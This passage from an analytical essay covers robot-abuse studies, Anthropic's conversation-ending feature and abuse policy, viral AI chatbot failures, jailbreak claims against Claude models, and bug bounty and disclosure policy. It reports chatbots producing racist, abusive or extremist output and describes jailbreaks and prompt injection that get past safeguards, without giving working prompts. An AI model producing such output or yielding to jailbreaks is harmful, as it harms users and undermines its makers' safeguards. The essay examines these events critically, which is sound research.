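Viewers were significantly angrier about the two robots that walked on two legs, even though the Spider suffered the worst damage. Tolj and colleagues found that shape hardly matters, but the comments they studied were about robots with names, animal-like bodies or human ones, and none were as machine-like as the Spider. The results may also differ because people who don't care about a robot don't comment.

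Each robot appeared in only one video, and the people and what they did to the robot differed between videos. For example, the laughter of the people kicking Two-Foot could explain some of the anger. The 2025 paper also calls the Unitree robot "fully humanoid" in one place and "four-legged" in another, which makes its interpretation of people's answers less reliable.

In their written answers, participants who watched the Spider mostly talked about property and whether the machine could feel. Those who watched the other robots often judged the people in the video instead, and one asked, "If you bully a machine, would you bully a child?" Support for legal protection was more limited. Among the more traditionally minded participants who saw a two-legged robot, about 40% favoured some protection and 60% opposed it.

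Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing a robot*, compared the abuse of a robot with the same abuse of a human. They used a parody of Boston Dynamics for which Corridor Digital had filmed an actor and then replaced him with a computer-generated robot. This let them show some participants the robot and others the actor, with the same kicks, insults and gunshots in both versions. Participants watched 14 clips and rated the abuse in each on a seven-point scale from "forbidden" to "required".

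The average rating was 2.53 for abuse of the robot and 2.40 for abuse of the human, both between "unacceptable" and "frowned upon". The difference wasn't significant (*p* = .275). With 127 participants in the analysis, the results fit anything from slightly harsher judgement of robot abuse to judgement about 0.4 points more lenient, so they don't prove that people judge the two equally. The researchers had excluded 39 people who had seen the video before or found it unrealistic. With them included, the gap grew to 0.20 points and came closer to significance (*p* = .076).

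The actor moved stiffly, like a robot, and survived being shot, so some viewers may have realized he was performing and judged his treatment leniently. Other research suggests that people do care more about living victims. Tolj and colleagues describe a study by Mattiassi and colleagues in which people felt the most empathy for a mistreated cat, a moderate amount for humanlike and animal-like robots, and little or none for machine-like ones.

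Bartneck and Keijsers found that when the victim fought back, participants saw the robot's actions as more abusive than the human's identical ones. They rated the human's retaliation at 3.74 and the robot's at 2.99. The researchers speculate that people view robots somewhat like animals, as deserving protection from cruelty but having no right to defend themselves. Films about robot uprisings could also make a robot that hits back look more threatening.

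### Does cruelty to machines spread?

All of these studies measure what people think of abuse when they see it. Kant's argument depends on the claim that abusing machines changes how someone later treats people, and no published study appears to show this. Studies of viewers can't show it unless they also measure what the viewers do afterwards.

The closest evidence is an experiment on insults, *Mindless Robots get Bullied* (2018), in which Merel Keijsers and Christoph Bartneck had people talk to a virtual robot and measured how aggressively they responded. People who thought the robot had less of a mind were more aggressive towards it. Denying that someone has a mind is also associated with aggression between humans, so bullying a robot may partly involve the same psychology. But the experiment didn't track how participants behaved afterwards, and some may have decided that the robot was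 mindless to excuse what they had just typed.

Violent video games offer a rough comparison, since players also practise cruelty on victims who feel nothing. Prescott, Sargent and Hull (2018) combined 24 studies of more than 17,000 young people and found that those who played violent games became slightly more physically aggressive over time. Przybylski and Weinstein (2019) found no link between violent games and aggression in about 1,000 British teenagers. If robot abuse has a similar effect, it is probably small. But kicking a robot, unlike playing a video game, uses the same movements as kicking a person.

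Researchers can't easily test this. Bartneck and Keijsers explain that ethics boards may refuse to let participants abuse robots, and that people tend to behave well when they know someone is watching. Researchers who got participants to destroy robots did so by instructing them to, so the experiments may have measured obedience instead of cruelty.

Livestreams could help, because the audience's chat is often public. Researchers could follow regular viewers of several channels and check whether they become more abusive towards other people in the chat after a streamer starts attacking robots. They could compare these viewers with those of channels where the streamer doesn't start doing this.

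Even a strong correlation between robot abuse and violence wouldn't show which causes the other. One participant in Yang and colleagues' study thought that people who treat robots badly probably want to treat people badly too. If so, the video reveals cruelty that was already there, and stopping the creator from making it wouldn't protect anyone.

### Sympathy as income

Hostile comments can help a video earn more, so creators can profit from viewers' sympathy for the machine, which might otherwise have restrained them. If humanlike robots make viewers angrier, as they did in Yang and colleagues' experiment, creators who want a response have a reason to use them. Tolj and colleagues noticed that comments on Boston Dynamics' videos were overwhelmingly about the brief moments of abuse, although the robots spent much of the time doing other things.

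Viewers who object to a video can leave a critical comment, which may show others that people disapprove but may also help the video reach them. On platforms that reward watch time, leaving early is less likely to help the video spread, but nobody else sees it as a protest. People can criticize a video publicly with less risk of promoting it by describing it without linking to it or reposting the footage.

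### Letting Claude end conversations

In August 2025, Anthropic gave two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the ability to end a conversation in its consumer apps. It said in *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) that the feature was mainly part of its exploratory work on AI welfare. The company was still unsure about the models' moral status, but wanted easy ways to reduce risks to their welfare, in case they had any.

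Anthropic's evidence came from tests before the release of Claude Opus 4. The model strongly preferred not to help with harmful tasks, showed "a pattern of apparent distress" when real users kept asking for harmful content, and tended to end such conversations in simulations when it could. But Anthropic trains its models to refuse harmful requests, and that training could produce the same preferences in a system that feels nothing. The tests therefore provide little evidence about whether Claude minds these requests.

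Claude may end a conversation only if the user asks it to, or as a last resort after several attempts to redirect the user have failed. Anthropic tells it not to end a conversation when someone may be about to harm themselves or others. After Claude ends a conversation, the user can immediately start a new one, or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

Because of these limits, the feature barely inconveniences ordinary users, but it is also a weak obstacle for creators. Engadget's *Anthropic's Claude AI now has the ability to end 'distressing' conversations* suggested that the feature could be the beginning of the end for the jailbreaking community, but jailbreakers were still working on Claude Fable 5 ten months later. A creator of mistreatment videos could even use an ended conversation as the climax.

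In the comments on the LessWrong post *Anthropic lets Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 end conversations*, one person with a background in security and compliance suggested that a model with concerns could file a confidential report, as an employee would. A report would let a human check whether the model had judged the user correctly, which ending the chat doesn't do.

Anthropic went further in October 2026, when it announced a rule against abuse of its models in its *2026 Usage Policy update*. The rule, which took effect on 12 November, bans "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" (quoted in CBS News, *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*). It applies only in extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration, dark themes in fiction, and testing and research.

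Claude's main form of enforcement is still ending the conversation, according to Sood's *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* reports that Claude can now also do this in the programming tool Claude Code. More generally, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) allows the company to warn, suspend or remove users who break its rules. Goa notes that Anthropic has never published figures on how often Claude ends conversations, so outsiders can't tell how many people the measure affects.

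William Hughes mocked the new rule in The A.V. Club's *Anthropic updates policies to outlaw "abusing" its imaginary friends*, joking about "the graphic horror of a chatbot typing 'Ow'". IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Usage Policy Ban on 'Abusive or Cruel Behavior' Toward Claude AI* (2026) describes a wider backlash, with arguments about users' control and whether anyone should treat software like a person. Someone who agrees with Bryson would object that the rule encourages people to confuse software with a person, and that Anthropic may benefit if its customers do.

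The wording of Anthropic's rule makes its effect on creators unclear. Anthropic says the rule is for people who are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose", but a streamer who insults Claude for an hour is obviously trying to entertain viewers and earn money, and a jailbreaker can say that the abuse was a test. Anthropic could still treat the stream as "needless" if it decides that entertainment doesn't make cruelty necessary. But it can't enforce its policy against someone who torments another company's model, and the person who ran the AI Torture Chamber on a MacBook didn't need any company's permission to continue.

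## Do viral failures change what AI companies test and fix?

Anthropic can remove a person who torments Claude, but a company whose chatbot fails in front of millions of people may have to change the chatbot. Switching it off is quicker than repairing the fault, and a company that learns from the episode will also test its next system for similar faults. Outsiders rarely see what a company tests, though they can easily see that a chatbot has gone offline.

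### Ten cases from 2016 to 2026

In most of these cases, people goaded an AI system, tricked it, or used it in a way its maker hadn't intended. The severity ratings are rough judgements of the harm each failure did or could have done.

| Date | What drew attention | Severity | What the company did | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | Twitter users got Microsoft's Tay to post racist and sexist messages | Medium | Took Tay offline and apologized | Offline within 24 hours of launch |
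| February 2023 | Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for a reporter during a long conversation | Low | Capped chats at 5 turns each and 50 a day | The day after the reporter's article |
| December 2023 | A Chevrolet dealer's chatbot "agreed" to sell a car for $1 | Low | Removed the chatbot | Within days |
| January 2024 | The parcel company DPD's chatbot swore and wrote a poem insulting DPD | Low | Disabled the AI part of the service | Immediately, according to DPD |
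| January 2025 | An engineer filmed a rifle that took spoken orders through ChatGPT | High | OpenAI cut off the engineer | After the videos spread |
| May 2025 | An AI-voiced Darth Vader swore at players of the game Fortnite | Low | Epic Games released a fix | Within 30 minutes, according to Epic |
| July 2025 | xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler on X | High | Deleted posts, restricted Grok and changed its instructions | Began the same day |
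| June 2026 | AI researchers and developers objected to hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 | No failure of safeguards | Anthropic backed down | About a day after launch |
| June 2026 | Pliny announced that he had "liberated" Fable 5 | Low, according to Anthropic | Reviewed the claim but announced no fix | Within days |
| June 2026 | An Amazon report on a Fable 5 jailbreak reached the US government | Low, according to Anthropic | Suspended two models, then added a classifier | Suspended at once, classifier announced 18 days later |

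Microsoft made the clearest promise to learn from its failure. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes Peter Lee of Microsoft Research, who wrote that Tay would return only when the company could "better anticipate malicious intent that conflicts with our principles and values". Seven years later, Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot, apparently without foreseeing how strangely it would behave in long conversations. Tay had picked up abuse from Twitter users, whereas Bing became erratic as a single conversation went on, so Bing's behaviour doesn't prove that Microsoft forgot about Tay.

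### Speed, severity and publicity

The speed of a company's response had little to do with how serious the failure was. Epic took half an hour to stop Darth Vader from swearing, and DPD disabled its chatbot over a rude poem, though neither failure endangered anyone. xAI also began to act on the day Grok praised Hitler, but the company said the faulty code behind the posts had been running for 16 hours.

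Publicity looks like a better explanation, but these cases can't prove it because almost nobody hears about the failures that companies fix or ignore in private. A fair test would compare public failures with equally serious ones reported privately. This comparison requires dates that companies have and outsiders mostly lack.

How a company responds depends largely on how easy the problem is to fix. DPD could switch off one part of its help service while staff kept answering customers. Microsoft had built Bing's relaunch around its chatbot, so it kept the chatbot and shortened the conversations. Anthropic took more than two weeks to train a new classifier, even with the US government waiting for the result.

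Publicity doesn't always bring a quick repair. In March 2026, developers discovered that Pepper, the restaurant chain Chipotle's ordering chatbot, could do much more than take orders. In June, Wright (2026) reported in *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* that a developer had gone viral for turning Pepper into a coding assistant and publishing instructions for doing the same to other companies' chatbots. The attention in March evidently hadn't deterred people from trying. Chipotle also had less reason to hurry than DPD did, since an ordering chatbot that writes code is more amusing than embarrassing.

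Who complains may matter more than how many people watch. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with covert limits on what it could do, and AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported the company's retreat the next day. Nobody had broken the model or made a funny video of it, but the people complaining were customers whose trust Anthropic needs, and the company could meet their demands without inventing anything new.

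### Two claims about the same model

Two claims about Fable 5's safeguards surfaced within days of each other. Pliny posted his publicly on X, while Amazon's researchers made theirs in a report that reached the US government.

Anthropic examined Pliny's examples and reviewed recent usage more widely. It told SecurityWeek that it had found no evidence of anyone getting past the safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous material. It also said that nearly all language models have long been open to the kind of coaxing Pliny used. Anthropic didn't announce a fix.

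Amazon's report led to a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. But Anthropic says this jailbreak wasn't serious either. Fable 5 wrote code to exploit a vulnerability in only one case, and every other model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

Only Amazon's report led to a fix, and the obvious difference is that it had prompted a government order that took two products off the market. Anthropic had to satisfy officials before it could sell them again. Amazon's technique also got past safeguards that Anthropic meant to hold, whereas Anthropic says that Pliny's didn't. If Anthropic is right about both claims, severity can't explain why only one led to a fix. Public attention can't either, since Pliny had plenty of it.

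0DIN, which runs a bounty platform for AI flaws, instead calls Pliny's viral post the "proximate cause" of the shutdown and says the attention brought Fable 5 to a regulator's notice. Anthropic's account of the cause is more credible, because the company reviewed Amazon's report with the government and 0DIN gives no sign of having had similar access. Pliny's post could still have made officials more nervous when they read the report, in which case a viral claim that Anthropic thought was wrong indirectly influenced the outcome.

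0DIN also says that it already had 11 working jailbreaks for Fable 5 while public discussion focused on one. It had found 130 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 91 for Opus 4.8. The suspension cut its testing of Fable 5 short, so 11 is a minimum, and Fable 5 may be less of an improvement than these counts suggest. 0DIN promotes its own scanner as a remedy, but its numbers still illustrate a problem with using headlines to set priorities, since a company that fixed only the famous jailbreak would have left at least ten others unfixed.

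Fixes also have drawbacks. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak has to cross a "safety margin" before it reaches anything dangerous. The company thinks that the jailbreaks reported by the end of June had got only a little way into that margin. Its new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, as Poireault (2026) also describes in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Blocked requests go to the less capable Opus 4.8, so programmers get worse service because of a jailbreak that, according to Anthropic, gave attackers nothing special. If every viral clip led to a fix like this, the model would become steadily more annoying to use and perhaps no safer.

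### The engineer with the rifle

OpenAI responded to a viral video in January 2025 by removing a customer. An engineer who calls himself STS 3D had mounted a rifle on a robotic arm and connected it to ChatGPT. In one clip, he says they are under attack from the front left and front right. The rifle swings from side to side firing blanks, and a polite voice offers further assistance. In another, he rides the machine as it moves.

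ZME Science reports that OpenAI ended his access after the videos spread, citing its policy against using its service to harm people or to develop or use weapons. OpenAI told the website Futurism that it had identified the violation and contacted him before Futurism asked about it. OpenAI's staff could still have learned about the rifle from the videos, so the statement doesn't settle whether publicity mattered.

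The engineer doesn't appear to have jailbroken anything. The technical details are unclear, but he probably used OpenAI's Realtime API, a service for building voice applications, to turn speech into commands for the arm. Other software could do the same job. OpenAI cut off his access but didn't announce any change that would stop other people from using its service in this way.

ZME Science also points out that OpenAI had dropped an explicit ban on military uses from its policies a year earlier, and that in December 2024 it had announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons company. A company can consistently work with a defence contractor and refuse to serve a stranger with a rifle in his garage, so these facts don't show that OpenAI minded the publicity more than the gun. Its stated reason is enough to explain what it did, and nobody outside OpenAI has the evidence to show that publicity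 mattered more.

### Does publicity steer red-teaming?

Publicity might even decide what testers look for, and some researchers did come to red-teaming because of what they saw online. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts and conversations for testing whether a language model will misbehave. The interviewees often said they became interested after seeing users bypass safeguards and post the results. One had seen Reddit users share detailed answers from ChatGPT about robbery. Another had watched anonymous users discuss how to "tame" a humanlike chatbot, and then collected their forum discussions for study.

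Public stunts can have a lasting influence if they get into these datasets, because other researchers reuse the data. But most of the well-known datasets seem to have other origins. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues compare four and list jailbreak prompts and community red-teaming as the basis for only one, BeaverTails. The others are based on ideas such as Anthropic's "helpful/harmless" framework or existing classifications of harm.

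The interviews also reveal little about AI companies, because 15 of the 22 interviewees were PhD students and only three of the 16 people invited from industry agreed to take part. Interviewees had other motives too, such as solving a technical problem, entering a competition or helping to apply the European Union's AI Act. The study is good evidence that public jailbreaks attract researchers, but weak evidence that they set a company's priorities.

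Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed examples from industry and the research literature and concluded that it was still unclear what "red-teaming" means. They think companies may use it effectively internally, but argue that presenting it as a solution to every risk comes close to "security theater", a display that makes people feel safer without making them safer.

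If Feffer and colleagues are right, a company could respond to a viral failure by announcing more red-teaming and change very little. This is a reason to distrust such announcements. It isn't evidence that viral clips determine what companies test, because a company could use superficial testing to reassure the public about biological weapons just as easily as about swearing.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that testers focus too narrowly on technical weaknesses in models, and that red-teaming should also question whether a proposed solution suits the problem. Testers who took this approach to DPD's failure would ask whether a parcel company needed a chatbot that could write poems, rather than collect more ways to make it swear. The paper's criticism doesn't fit well with the idea that publicity determines what companies test.

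Microsoft's testers describe a more systematic approach in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). They work from a threat model, a structured account of who or what might cause a failure, how it could happen and what harm would follow. They also try to imitate real attacks on a whole product, not just the language model. This makes their testing less likely to follow the latest viral clip. But people still decide which threats to include, and Microsoft's testers may well remember Tay, the company's own chatbot, when they do.

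Companies' safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they assess before releasing a model, also prioritise severe harms. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework concentrates on biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI that improves itself. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards against hacking. No one outside the company could have made a viral video of the model by then, so Anthropic must have been responding to something else, most likely the model's abilities.

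### What bounties leave out

Bug bounties are better evidence of a company's priorities than its general statements, because the company pays for the reports. Google's published rules (2023) excluded many unimpressive jailbreaks from the start. An answer to a harmful question didn't qualify if the same answer was already available online.

In October 2025 Google launched a separate bounty for its AI products that excludes jailbreaks. It rewards attacks such as those that change a victim's account, leak private data or steal parts of a model. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes Google as saying that a bounty isn't "the right format for addressing content-related issues". Google still wants people to report these issues through the feedback tools in its products, with details of the model and the context, but it doesn't pay for the reports.

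*Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program* (OpenAI, 2026) also excludes jailbreaks. Its examples of what doesn't count are a model using rude language and a model returning information that is easy to find with a search engine, which together cover a large share of viral chatbot clips. The program does accept prompt injections, in which an attacker plants text that hijacks someone else's AI agent, if they can make the agent do harm or leak private information. The attack must work at least half the time, while a video creator needs a trick to work only once on camera.

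The largest rewards are for biology. OpenAI and Anthropic run private programmes that pay for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of dangerous questions.

| Programme | What it pays for | Top reward |
|---|---|---|
| Google's AI bounty, October 2025 | Attacks on users' accounts and data, and other security or abuse flaws | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, March 2026 | Hijacked agents, leaked company information, account abuse | $7,500 |
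| OpenAI's Bio Bounty, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks on biological dangers | $50,000 |
| Anthropic's Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | $35,000 |

The figure with bonuses comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, and the $7,500 from Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

Viral failures do not seem to determine what companies pay people to find. None of the ten cases in the first table involved biological weapons, yet OpenAI has kept its attention on biology through several models, rather than on failures such as chatbots praising Hitler. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) asked for one prompt that could get ChatGPT Agent to answer ten biological and chemical questions, and later rounds covered GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

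However, the rules cover only what companies will pay outsiders to report, and their own staff may test for other failures. A company might test for racist replies every day but refuse to pay for reports of them. Any popular chatbot will eventually say something offensive to somebody, so paying for every such report could be very expensive and make the useful reports harder to find. Companies may also find it cheaper to test for rudeness themselves, whereas few people have the expertise to judge an answer about a virus.

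Anthropic evidently wants to hear about jailbreaks that are already public, but it pays only for novel ones. One stated aim of its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is to provide a central, legitimate channel for reporting public jailbreaks. On 30 June 2026, the company also announced a channel for reporting potential hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5 and said it was setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

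### Prizes against views

A bounty seems to pay much better than a viral video. OpenAI offers $50,000 for one universal jailbreak (*OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty*, 2026). To earn that much at the reported rates for YouTube Shorts, a creator would need between 500 million and 1.7 billion views. A long video that earned $2.20 per thousand views would need about 23 million.

The prizes are also growing. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in an early programme, then up to $25,000 for jailbreaks of an unreleased safety system on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and now offers $35,000. OpenAI doubled its top reward from $25,000 to $50,000 in July 2026. Companies may now value these reports more, or they may have to pay more because universal jailbreaks have become harder to find.

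But most people who enter win nothing. In one test of its classifiers, Anthropic asked participants to get a model to answer all ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying over two months, and none succeeded. Even if one of them had won the full $15,000, the group would have averaged at most $5 an hour. A creator who fails to break a chatbot can still publish its funniest refusals.

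Bounties and videos also reward mostly different things. Someone who gets a delivery company's chatbot to swear can't sell that to OpenAI or Google, and beating a robot with a chair doesn't qualify for a bounty either, so neither creator loses prize money by posting the video. A bounty competes with a video only when someone finds a jailbreak good enough to win, which few creators ever will.

For the few who could win, secrecy is the main drawback. OpenAI's biology programme and Anthropic's both require participants to sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's participants may say they took part, but they can't disclose a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it. They lose most of what an audience could give them, because they can't show their followers the jailbreak, get credit from other jailbreakers for inventing it or use it as a work sample.

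Some jailbreakers also object on principle to staying silent, and a larger prize wouldn't resolve that objection for someone with Pliny's views about openness.

Open contests can offer both money and recognition. In February 2025 Anthropic ran a week-long public challenge whose eight levels let people see how they compared with each other. One of Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' interviewees entered a red-teaming competition at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in 2024 and later did bigger research projects on the subject. Contests like these draw on some of the same motives as viral videos, such as wanting to be first and to be known for it. But because the organizers choose the target, contests are less likely than a crowd of bored users to uncover a failure that nobody had thought of.

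### Publish or report privately?

People who favour publishing can point to computer security. Anthropic notes that the security community has long considered it a net benefit to find vulnerabilities and disclose them responsibly, because the reports help defenders more than attackers. It says the US government has taken the same position.

That tradition doesn't clearly protect a jailbreak video. Responsible disclosure usually means telling the company first and giving it time to repair the fault, often 90 days, before telling everyone else. When a software flaw is made public, the people who run the software can install the repair, but ChatGPT users can't patch a published jailbreak and have to wait for OpenAI to fix it. Anthropic also says that jailbreaks are generally harder to find and fix than ordinary software flaws. A creator who posts a working method on launch day therefore helps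 attackers immediately, while any help to defenders comes later, if at all.

The danger of publishing a jailbreak depends on what it lets people do. Showing how to make an AI Darth Vader swear does almost no harm, and it may save another company from the same embarrassment. A universal jailbreak for questions about biological weapons could help someone kill many people. The decision to publish is hardest to settle when a technique makes a model slightly useful to criminals and nobody knows how many of them will see the post.

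Secrecy also has drawbacks. If Anthropic fixes a jailbreak and the finder can't describe it, another company may remain vulnerable to the same technique without knowing. Outsiders also have to take the company's word that a fix works. Anthropic says US government researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong", but people who don't know the technique in Amazon's report can't check the 99% figure.

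Anthropic's draft severity scale may even encourage people to publish jailbreaks. The company proposes to use the scale to decide how urgently it responds, and publication raises a jailbreak's score. A public jailbreak can therefore get a faster fix than one that gives attackers the same new ability but has been kept confidential by a trusted reporter. This ranking makes sense because a public technique is more dangerous, but a jailbreaker who has waited months for a reply to a private report could reasonably conclude that posting the jailbreak would work better.

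A deadline would reduce that temptation. The finder would report a jailbreak privately and could publish it after a fixed period, with a longer wait for the most dangerous ones. The same scale offers some support for this, because it measures a jailbreak against the tools that attackers already have. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell, a software vulnerability from December 2021, would have been serious before anyone else had found it, but would rate zero today because every scanner now detects it. Waiting can therefore make some jailbreaks safe to publish even if the company never fixes them.

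A deadline wouldn't suit creators who depend on being first, since few people will watch a clip about a model that came out three months ago. These creators could publish right away but leave out the method, showing only that the safeguards failed and how many attempts it took. Viewers would then have to trust the creator, and they have little reason to, because other clips have been faked. To address this, the creator could share the method privately with an independent tester, who would repeat it and publicly confirm the result.
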